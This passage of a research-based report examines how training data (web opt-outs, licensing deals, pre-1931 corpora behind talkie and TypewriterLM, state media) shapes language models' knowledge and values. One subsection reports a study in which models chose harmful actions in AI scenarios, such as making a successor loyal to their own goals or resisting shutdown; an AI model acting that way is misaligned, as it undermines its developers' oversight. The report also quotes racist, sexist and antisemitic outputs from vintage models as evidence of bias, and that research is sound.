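Default settings like this reached between 60% and 95% of a company's customers, while settings that owners had to switch on reached 2.1% at most. A few software companies can therefore add or remove a noticeable share of the text in a small language. The text affected in this case is probably mostly product descriptions, but a blogging service could add or remove personal writing in the same way.

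In each country, popular sites were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest. The true opt-out rates are probably higher, because Lawenda took the site lists from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block it. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. These figures cover only Central Europe, and rates could be very different in countries with different software companies.

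### Whether permitted text is enough

The Swiss results suggest that in January 2025 a developer could drop the English sites that had opted out without a measurable loss of general knowledge in a small model. They don't show that a developer can manage with openly licensed text alone, because the compliant corpus kept 92% of the original tokens and most of those web pages are still in copyright. Common Corpus is a different body of text. When Langlais and colleagues compared it with FineWeb's thousand largest domains, less than 2% of the pages overlapped.

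Old books and newspapers, official documents, code and science make up 93% of Common Corpus, and about two-thirds of GPT-NL's public Dutch text is official. This mix suits a model that has to read laws or write programs. It is less useful for the questions people also ask about current politics, medicine, popular culture and their own towns. Because the corpora are open, anyone can inspect the text, correct it or train on it again.

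The finding that news hardly matters may not hold for smaller languages. In Norway's experiment, newspapers improved a Norwegian model more than any other single type of text. The studies' different designs may explain part of the difference, but other sites probably also copy English news far more widely than Norwegian or Dutch news. A report on a council vote in a Norwegian or Dutch town may appear nowhere else.

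The finding could also become outdated for English text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from popular sites and found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. If sites that republish news also start to opt out, corpora that respect opt-outs will lose the copies that protected the Swiss models, as well as the originals.

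A developer with a small budget could still take most of its text from free sources. The evidence so far suggests it should spend its money on recent news in smaller languages, as GPT-NL did, and on medical writing that isn't openly licensed.

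## Models trained only on old books: talkie and the 1913 model

Common Corpus mixes old books with recent laws, code and research papers, but several research groups have trained "vintage" models on old text alone. These groups keep modern writing out of pretraining as far as they can, so their models are the clearest test of how copyright dates and library collections affect the knowledge and opinions in a model's answers.

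### A cutoff set by US copyright law

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They drew on existing collections such as Harvard's Institutional Books and the Internet Archive, a US digital library.

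The corpus stops at the end of 1930 because later works were still in copyright in the United States. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) quotes Duvenaud explaining on a podcast that this was the latest date with "almost zero legal headaches".

In 1998, Congress extended US copyright for works of this age from 75 years after publication to 95. Without the extension, the same rule would have put the cutoff at the end of 1950, and the developers could have trained the model on reports of the Holocaust, Indian independence and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

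The developers also limited the corpus to English, because checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents and all three are native English speakers. They call adding other languages a high priority, and estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text.

### Where talkie trails its web-trained twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. According to talkie's release notes, the twin can be used for controlled comparisons, since the two models have the same architecture and used the same amount of computation.

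The two models do about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie does worse on tests of knowledge. This is partly because some questions would make no sense to someone in 1930, and removing them roughly halves the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that OCR errors and differences in subject matter explain the rest, but they don't report how much each contributes.

Programming is a clear case of missing subject matter. The team gave vintage and web-trained models of various sizes some example Python programs and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse, and solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Cleaner scans of old books would do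 little to close this gap, because the books lack the computer code found in FineWeb.

### What OCR errors cost

Levine and colleagues measured the effect of OCR errors separately by training models on OCR versions of pre-1931 texts and on human transcriptions of the same texts, then comparing the models on 63 tests. With the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional OCR achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The team doesn't give the formula behind these percentages, so readers can't convert them into test scores or use them to work out how much of talkie's gap comes from OCR.

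The errors can be severe. In the team's sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" becomes "e^merald ^reen", and whole phrases further down the page are unreadable.

OCR systems built on AI models make fewer mistakes, but the team found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. PleIAs accepted a similar risk when it used a modern model to correct text for Common Corpus. Levine and colleagues are instead developing their own OCR system for historical documents.

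Conventional OCR works best on clean scans with simple layouts, so a model probably learns more per page from well-printed books than from crowded newspapers. This would favour writing that publishers thought worth printing well, even when the corpus contains both books and newspapers.

### A corpus from one university's library

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. They chose 1913 because it was the last year before the First World War. They have released the 54-billion-token corpus, so its sources are easier to examine than talkie's.

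| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books (Harvard) | 52,736 million | 97.68% |
| British Library books | 915 million | 1.69% |
| UK parliamentary debates | 193 million | 0.36% |
| Royal Society scientific papers | 70 million | 0.13% |
| Trials at the Old Bailey, a London criminal court | 39 million | 0.07% |
| Literary texts, dialogues, tracts and pamphlets | 32 million | 0.06% |

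The team kept a Harvard book only if both of its OCR scores were above 92 out of 100, although the collection's average is 88. This filter and the other cuts removed roughly half of the about 106 billion English tokens in Harvard's release. The exact share is uncertain because the two projects counted tokens differently.

The table below compares the two vintage models with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model from 2025. The first two tests are school science exams. In the third, the model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday activity. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

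| Model | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday activities | Everyday activities, in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

For the last column, the team selected questions about fairly timeless activities, like cooking and fishing, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the style of the 1800s. "Baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM trails GPT-2 XL by almost 13 points on the questions in modern prose but by only about one on the rewritten versions. Tests in present-day English can therefore make a model trained on old books look less capable than it is. The rewriting did not significantly change talkie's score, so language style may explain less of the gap between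 talkie and its twin.

TypewriterLM does poorly on questions about its own period. Luo and colleagues asked the models to explain historical events from Wikipedia timelines and give the year of each. A follow-up version of TypewriterLM, trained to answer questions, was correct on 6.2% of 576 events before the cutoff, and talkie's chat version was correct on 34.5% of 719. The team used only events that a modern Gemini model could also explain, so the test favours events people remember now over those that mattered to readers in 1913.

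### Later facts in volumes with early dates

Some newer text still got into both corpora. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as US president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The released version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern introductions to old books and wrong catalogue dates can cause such leaks.

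Luo and colleagues traced one cause of the model's knowledge of later events to library catalogues, which may list every volume of a journal or series under the year it began. The model gave 1918 as the founding year of the Czechoslovak republic, probably because its training data included a later volume of a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which has appeared since 1789.

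The measured leakage is small. Even under the more lenient scoring, TypewriterLM showed knowledge of at most 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, and talkie about 0.9%. But a model that can explain so few events from its own period would probably fail to explain most leaked ones too. Luo and colleagues also warn that their test could not detect social values from after 1913, which may have leaked as well. A few pages about the Civil Rights Act might affect answers about segregation even if the model can't recall the law.

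### Race, women's rights and empire

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on values. The study turned 12 questions from old American opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household, and others were about contraception, abortion, the death penalty, same-sex relations and women in high political office. Talkie and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, both completed each sentence with a verdict and a reason.

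The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called the death penalty for murder "justifiable". On euthanasia and on spanking children, some of its answers were in favor and some were against.

The ten disagreements overstate how far the models differ on morality in general, because the researchers chose contested topics. GPT-5.5 also took no position in 94 of 300 initial attempts. The researchers then required it to choose a side, so some of the disagreement may involve opinions that GPT-5.5 wouldn't normally express.

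Yakura and colleagues compared talkie with the earliest available polls on eight of the questions, and it agreed with the majority on five. Random guessing would match the majority on at least five about 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so a mismatch could also mean opinion changed after talkie's cutoff. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that talkie reproduces the opinions of most Americans in 1930.

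Polay, Farr and Jack, three doctoral students who work on AI and historical sources, quote harsher answers. When a user asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it generated a refusal that included the words "Black and white should be kept separate". Another answer was that women are intellectually inferior to men. Polay and colleagues don't report how often talkie gives such answers.

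There is much less evidence on empire. None of the 12 survey questions is about colonial rule. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares using the model to talking with "an educated gentleman of the high imperial era", but this is a reviewer's impression and doesn't show what text talkie would produce about British rule in India or American rule in the Philippines.

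Small models trained on Polish text from before 1918, described in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), show similar prejudice. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model produced the antisemitic stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model imitated a population report and invented the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and then, three lines later, 82,000 Jews in the whole province. A neutral prompt about news from Warsaw produced a birth notice. *Wieszcz-XIX* points out that the hostile passages show only that the prejudice can be elicited, because the prompt named the topic. The question about a Black professor has the same limitation.

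### Whose opinions these are

Both corpora overrepresent people who could write, find a publisher and have their work preserved. Polay and colleagues argue that talkie's corpus is probably dominated by white, male and elite writers. They add that much writing was never printed, much of what was printed remains undigitized, and most digitized handwriting has no transcription. A domestic servant's letters from 1910, for example, could be included only if someone had preserved, digitized and transcribed them.

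Luo and colleagues say their model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". They note that the Harvard books lean towards American publications and that most of the remaining sources are British. The corpus has no dedicated records from the rest of the English-speaking world and no sources in other languages. The model's information about British India would therefore come largely from books that Harvard acquired and from speeches in the London parliament, which had very few Indian members before 1913.

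A model's typical answer can leave out even the views of people who did publish. Black scholars and campaigners for women's suffrage wrote a great deal before 1931, and talkie's corpus very likely contains some of their work. But Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each sentence and generally used one that took the more common side. If 60% of a model's answers favoured one side, that side would be the majority in a sample of 25 about 85% of the time, and the chosen answer would then leave out the view expressed in the other 40%.

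Talkie's corpus also spans a century of text, not just the opinions of 1930. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well models represent the past, points out that training on this text doesn't guarantee that the model can tell the decades apart. Talkie was only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models did better. Its answer to a question about women's abilities could therefore draw more on a book from 1860 than on anything written after American women gained the vote in 1920.

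Users may still take such answers as evidence about the whole period. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in the United States and Britain interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among talkie users and from 5.54 to 5.39 among GPT-5.5 users. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating a vintage model as a person from the past and describe it as an extension of what people wrote and preserved.

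### A modern model as judge

Talkie's pretraining text is old, but its chat version also depends on a modern assistant. Levine and colleagues began post-training with questions and answers drawn from old reference books, such as encyclopedias, cookbooks and an etiquette manual from 1859. Talkie then answered a range of new prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well the answers followed instructions. The team used these ratings in direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. For each pair of answers, training increases this quantity:

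log(P_new(preferred) ÷ P_old(preferred)) − log(P_new(rejected) ÷ P_old(rejected))

Here P_old is the probability of an answer before this stage and P_new is its probability during training. The formula does not include Claude's reasons for rating one answer higher. If Claude tends to rate polite or balanced answers higher, training will make politeness and balance more common, even though the team asked Claude to rate only how well answers followed instructions. Finally, the team trained talkie on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

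Claude's average rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five during training. A smaller version of talkie also picked up modern habits from the process, such as answering in "listicles", the numbered lists common on websites. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. They hope eventually to use vintage models as judges.

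The chat version is also less independent of copyrighted text than the pretrained model. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the release, Willison (2026) uses "vegan" to describe models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text. He thinks the pretrained talkie qualifies but the chat version doesn't, because modern models helped to train it. Anthropic, which has trained models on in-copyright books, also supported the project with funding and computing power.

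Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's answers during post-training. They accepted an example answer only if it met this condition:

words in the answer ⊆ words in the source passage ∪ a short list of function words

The source passages all date from before 1914. Function words are terms such as "the" and "this". Software allowed small corrections for OCR errors and word endings. A few of the training conversations use speeches from the British parliament between 1853 and 1864, when women could not vote or be members. But Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions and a modern model helped choose which answers to keep, so present-day judgements could still affect which old passages TypewriterLM learns to imitate.

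Post-training can change measured behaviour a great deal without any new historical documents. In the test on historical events, the pretrained talkie gave correct answers for 2.9% of events before its cutoff, and the chat version did so for 34.5%. Much of this gain probably comes from learning to answer questions instead of continuing text. Answers to questions about values could be just as sensitive to post-training.

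A hostile answer from the chat version is fairly good evidence that its corpus contained hostile views, because Claude is unlikely to have rated them highly. A tolerant answer is harder to interpret, since it could come from a reformer's book or from Claude's ratings. It is unclear how much this problem affects the 12 survey questions, because Yakura and colleagues describe their version of talkie as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as having no instruction tuning in another.

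Critics also disagree about whether developers should add modern values deliberately. Polay and colleagues object that the talkie team did little to prevent bigoted answers in post-training. The team argued that such guardrails would put its "thumb on the scale", and later added a filter that hides flagged answers until the user asks to see them. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is incomplete and, at best, a narrow view of the past. *Wieszcz-XIX* argues that suppressing prejudiced output would make its models less useful for historical research. The warning Polay and colleagues want would inform users without changing that output.

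Comparing talkie with its web-trained twin would be a better test of how pretraining text affects values. Yakura and colleagues recommend using the twin in future experiments because GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, style and post-training, as well as in the age of its text. Researchers could give the same unfinished sentences to the pretrained versions of both models, whose answers haven't yet been influenced by Claude or any other judge, and report how often each side appears instead of choosing one answer.

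## From training text to the values an assistant expresses

A corpus as unusual as talkie's clearly affects a model's opinions, but a licensing deal changes a much smaller part of the training text. Whether such a small change can affect an assistant's values depends partly on what "values" means. People often use "value alignment" to refer to two separate questions. One is whose values a model's answers express, for example whether its views on divorce are closer to Swedes' or Jordanians'. The other is whether the model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it accepts being shut down. An assistant could follow its developer's wishes perfectly and still give moral advice that most of its users would reject.

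### Placing a model on a map of values

Researchers usually approach the first question with surveys that people have already answered. The World Values Survey asks representative samples in 120 countries and territories about religion, family, work and politics. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use ten such questions, on subjects including trust, abortion and the importance of God, to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

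Researchers can put the same questions to a model, calculate its two scores (x and y) and measure how far it is from a country:

distance = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, score OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.66 for self-expression and 0.18 for secular values. A hypothetical country scoring 0.66 and −0.82 would differ from it by 3.00 and 1.00, so the distance between them would be √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16.

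*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) is the best-known study of this kind. It compared the answers of five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, with those of 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The distance between GPT-4o's answers and Finland's was 0.20, compared with 4.10 for Jordan. Tao and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which their study could not separate: the English prompts, the training corpus and the values of a development team based in the United States.

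Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from China, were all in the self-expression half. The developer's country was a poor guide to a model's exact position. By their coordinates, OpenAI's GPT-4o is 0.83 units from Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but 3.05 from GPT-4o mini, which is also from OpenAI.

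These exact positions are unreliable, however. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative, one model moved by as much as 2.41. That is about the distance between GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same study. The researchers summarize the problem as a ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) ÷ variation between models

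The ratio was above 1 for 42% of model-question pairs, meaning that noise exceeded the differences the test was meant to detect. The models' shared lean towards self-expression is better supported than any claim about where any individual model belongs.

A single point on a map also hides disagreement within a country. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) instead defines cultural alignment as reproducing the spread of a population's answers. Some Danes oppose abortion, for example, although the subject is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. In the study, the value profiles of most pairs of countries correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that correlates well with one country may correlate almost as well with many others.

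### Prompt language and the developer's country

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking a model a question in Arabic, for example, brings its answers closer to those of Arabic speakers, as might happen if models absorbed values along with language. They put 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the models' answers and people's answers was between 0.31 and 0.37 when the questions were in English. Asking in the local language narrowed the gap by 0.012 for Gemini and widened it slightly for the other three.

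The language of a prompt changes what models write about politics, but it doesn't reliably make them represent that language's speakers. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against. Language, including its interactions with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model accounted for 12%. The pattern across languages was similar in all 11 models, but it matched differences in cultural values no better than chance.

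The 62% is language's share of the systematic variation, which was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between prompts in the same language on the same topic. Language therefore accounted for about 7% of all variation, and the choice of model for 1% to 2%. Every model received the same translated phrases, so Amayuelas and colleagues can't rule out that the wording of the translations produced some of the pattern.

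An earlier study found a clearer effect of who built the model. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

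The two studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. A developer in Beijing has legal reasons to control how a model describes Xi Jinping, but may have no particular position on renewable energy. Buyl and colleagues also included Russian and Arab developers, while the later study did not. Neither study changed the training text, so neither can show how much of the variation came from pretraining.

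### Political content in pretraining

Open corpora let researchers compare a model's opinions directly with its training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the English text behind three model families. Every dataset contained between 1.66 and 6.28 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated at 0.88 with those in the models' answers, and most models already showed the pattern before post-training.

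The correlation doesn't prove that pretraining caused the opinions. For Olmo 3, the only one of the three models with open post-training data, the sample answers in that data leaned further left than the pretraining corpus, so both stages pushed the model in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues also deliberately picked corpora with little overlap and found that their positions on the eight issues were very similar. This is some evidence that replacing one large collection of English web text with another would barely change a model's politics.

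The source of the text matters more with state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, for wording from articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

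The researchers then tested for a causal effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with little Chinese training data, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version received articles scripted by the state, another received other state-controlled news on similar events, and a third received random Chinese web pages. Each version then went through the same standard post-training in English.

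After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers about China that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, and spread more to Japanese than to languages with less similar scripts.

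This shows that an effect of added text can survive post-training, but the effect would probably be smaller if the same articles were part of an ordinary corpus. The articles came last before post-training, the model had been trained on little other Chinese text, and the post-training was in English. A commercial developer would mix the articles with far more Chinese text and post-train the model in Chinese as well.

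Commercial models nevertheless show a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time when the question wasn't about China. In a test of 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more answers in its national language tended to favour its government compared with answers in English. Waight and colleagues found similar results with newer models shortly before publication.

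The problem may be greatest in languages with few other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. The developers of a European model filtered state propaganda out of their Russian-language text for a similar reason. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russia suppresses other views, which leaves the official one overrepresented on the web.

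Paywalls and opt-outs can add to this imbalance, because state-owned outlets often leave their articles free to read. Suppose, as an invented example, that a language has 1,000 articles from state media and 1,000 from independent newspapers. If the newspapers that published 550 of the independent articles block AI crawlers, the state's share of what remains rises from 50% to 69%. Licensing those 550 articles would bring it back to 50%. A deal could therefore affect the political balance of a corpus even if it added little to its size.

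### Stories about AI and a model's later behaviour

Pretraining text might also affect whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Web text includes many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model that learns to predict such text might behave the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each.

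The researchers compared four versions of the model. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action before post-training.

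| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, based on the published method for Olmo 3. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the documents about good behaviour. The gap was 36 points before post-training and 25 afterwards, so roughly 70% of it remained. That percentage is approximate because the prompts before and after differed.

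The documents about bad behaviour had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make it easier to correct in post-training. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harmful effect persisted, so timing matters as well as content.

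The test differs greatly from real use because the models are small and choosing between two written options is much simpler than working as an agent for hours. Each run also used only one random seed. The post-training examples mainly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and barely covered AI systems seeking power, so better-targeted post-training might have narrowed the gap further. The added documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

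### What post-training can override

Besides sample answers and ratings, developers can use written principles to change a pretrained model's values directly. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to such principles, and the results become training data. Tice and colleagues did not test constitutional AI, so their experiment can't show whether the effects of pretraining would persist after it.

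The sample answers appear to have a large and rapid effect. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, post-trained four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, it barely became more neutral but became 15 points more likely to answer in favour of immigration.

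The WildChat result also shows that values can pass from one assistant to another. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and the models trained on them learned to do the same. A developer could license newspapers with strong opinions and then train the model on sample answers that express none.

Preference training, the next stage, had less effect. The preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset usually took similar positions, so training on them did little to change the model's positions. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When they built pairs of answers with opposite positions, preference training could change the model's values considerably.

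These experiments show that post-training matters, but Bhatia and colleagues gave the same models different post-training and didn't compare its effect with that of pretraining. Tice and colleagues also found large effects when they gave different models the same post-training, so neither stage alone determines the result. Pretraining probably matters most on topics and in languages that the post-training data hardly covers. That would explain why so much of the effect survived in the AI scenarios and in Chinese answers after English post-training, but no one has tested this directly.

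### Loss of diversity in aligned models

Post-training can also remove variety that a model learned in pretraining. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared book reviews on Goodreads with reviews that models wrote of the same 742 books. Software scored each review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The table shows the share of books whose reviews averaged more than 0.95.

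| Source of reviews | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, pretrained only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 with training on sample conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, which also had training on human preferences | 82.1% |

The pretrained model was nearly as critical as the human reviewers, so it had learned what a bad review looks like. Post-training made such reviews rare. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person lowered its figure only to 58.1%. People who rate answers may generally prefer a positive tone, and training on their ratings would then spread that preference to tasks where it doesn't belong. Wu and colleagues also found that narrowing had a benefit in programming, where models' solutions were less varied than people's but more often correct.

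Llama 2 is long out of date, but newer work suggests the same. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that pretrained models predict human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, though the difference is small on average. Across generations of Qwen models, the pretrained versions became better at predicting people, and the gap between them and the post-trained versions grew. The paper argues that more predictable answers from post-trained models don't alone explain the result.

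A narrower range of answers affects cultural representation mainly by hiding minority opinions. A developer might license a newspaper that argued against its country's majority for decades, and the pretrained model might learn those arguments well. If post-training then teaches the model to give one agreeable answer, users will seldom see those arguments unless they ask for them.

### From a licensing deal to an answer

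A licensing deal affects the values an assistant expresses only if the deal changes the training corpus, the new text changes what the model associates with a subject, those associations survive post-training, and they then affect the answers people receive. Researchers have measured parts of each step, but no published study follows a licensed text through all four.

| Link | What researchers have measured | What is still inferred |
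|---|---|---|
| From deal to corpus share | Shares of licensed text in a few documented corpora, such as Norway's | Shares in the leading commercial models |
| From corpus share to associations | Recall of names, foods and clothing; political slant after training on state media | The effect of licensed books or newspapers on moral judgements |
| From associations to the post-trained model | Effects that survived in models of 6.9 and 13 billion parameters | Survival through the much longer post-training of leading models |
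| From the post-trained model to answers | Survey answers, essays on set topics and some real users' questions about China | Most everyday advice |

The first link is the least documented, because the buyers don't disclose how they use what they license. The third link varies with the kind of effect. In Norway's experiment, the advantage of the added text shrank after instruction tuning, whereas most of the effect in the AI scenarios remained.

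Under some conditions, a small share of the corpus can be enough to influence a model's behaviour. In one version of an experiment by Tice and colleagues, they added about 500 million tokens of documents on good behaviour, or 0.09% of the total, at the end of pretraining. After post-training, this model made harmful choices only two percentage points more often than the model given about ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining. The books in Wiley's licensing service would make up a share similar to that 0.09% in a 10-trillion-token corpus.

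The comparison is limited because each scenario had about 2,800 synthetic documents that all recommended the same choice, whereas a publisher's catalogue covers thousands of subjects and its authors disagree. A typical licensing deal is therefore more likely to add knowledge across many fields than to push a model towards one opinion. It could have a stronger effect on values if the licensed text made up most of the training data on a subject, or if the developer used it late in training. Scripted state media are much more like the synthetic documents, because many outlets repeat the same phrases about the same few subjects.

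### Knowing a tradition without endorsing it

Even if licensed text reaches a model and survives post-training, the model can represent a culture's writing without endorsing its values. Wedgwood and colleagues found evidence of this. When they told GPT-5.4 that the user was from a particular country, the average gap between its answers and those of people there was 0.336. When they asked it to predict what someone from that country would say, the gap fell to 0.270. Prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, while Claude did about equally well however they mentioned the country.

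Tao and colleagues had seen a similar effect in GPT-4o. When they prompted it to answer as an average person from Jordan, its distance from Jordan's position on the map fell from 4.10 to 0.36. GPT-4o had evidently learned a good deal about how Jordanians tend to answer, but it did not answer that way by default. More Jordanian text might make it better at predicting Jordanians' answers without changing its default answers.

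A developer may also have good reasons not to match a country's majority, so comparing a model's answers with survey responses can't settle whose opinions it ought to express. The survey questions include whether homosexuality is justifiable, and in many countries most people say it isn't. An assistant that matched them would score well on cultural alignment but give some users answers they would find degrading.

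A model can't weigh traditions it barely knows. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked the open model OLMo-7B about food and clothing in 110 cultures and traced its answers to its training data. The model named more items it had memorized as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the data. For some rare cultures it named no such items, and it tended to name very common items whatever the culture. The study covered only one small model, and food is much simpler than ethics. Still, a model that can't name a culture's clothing is unlikely to have learned how its elders settle land disputes.

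Predicting survey answers is also weak evidence that a model understands a tradition. World Values Survey results are public, so a model could learn from an English report that most Jordanians consider religion very important, without being trained on any Jordanian writer's work. The report would supply the majority's conclusion but not the arguments for it or the disagreements among religious scholars. The models in Wedgwood and colleagues' study improved most on widely discussed subjects such as religion and gender roles, and had more difficulty with trust in institutions and democracy.

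Licensing affects an assistant's reply most when the relevant arguments appear only in obscure books and newspapers, which add most to a model's knowledge. Suppose someone asks how three siblings should divide their parents' farm. A model trained on local court reports and memoirs could explain why custom gives the house to the youngest child, who cared for the parents, and why some families now reject that custom. Its post-training would still influence whether it recommended the custom, an equal division or neither.

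## Rules and proposals that would change what gets in

Commercial developers have little reason to seek out the obscure books and newspapers that would add the most to a model's knowledge. Laws and public money could change that, but each measure affects a different step in how an author's work reaches a model. Some would add a great deal of text from the same kinds of authors that models already learn from.

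### What disclosure laws have revealed

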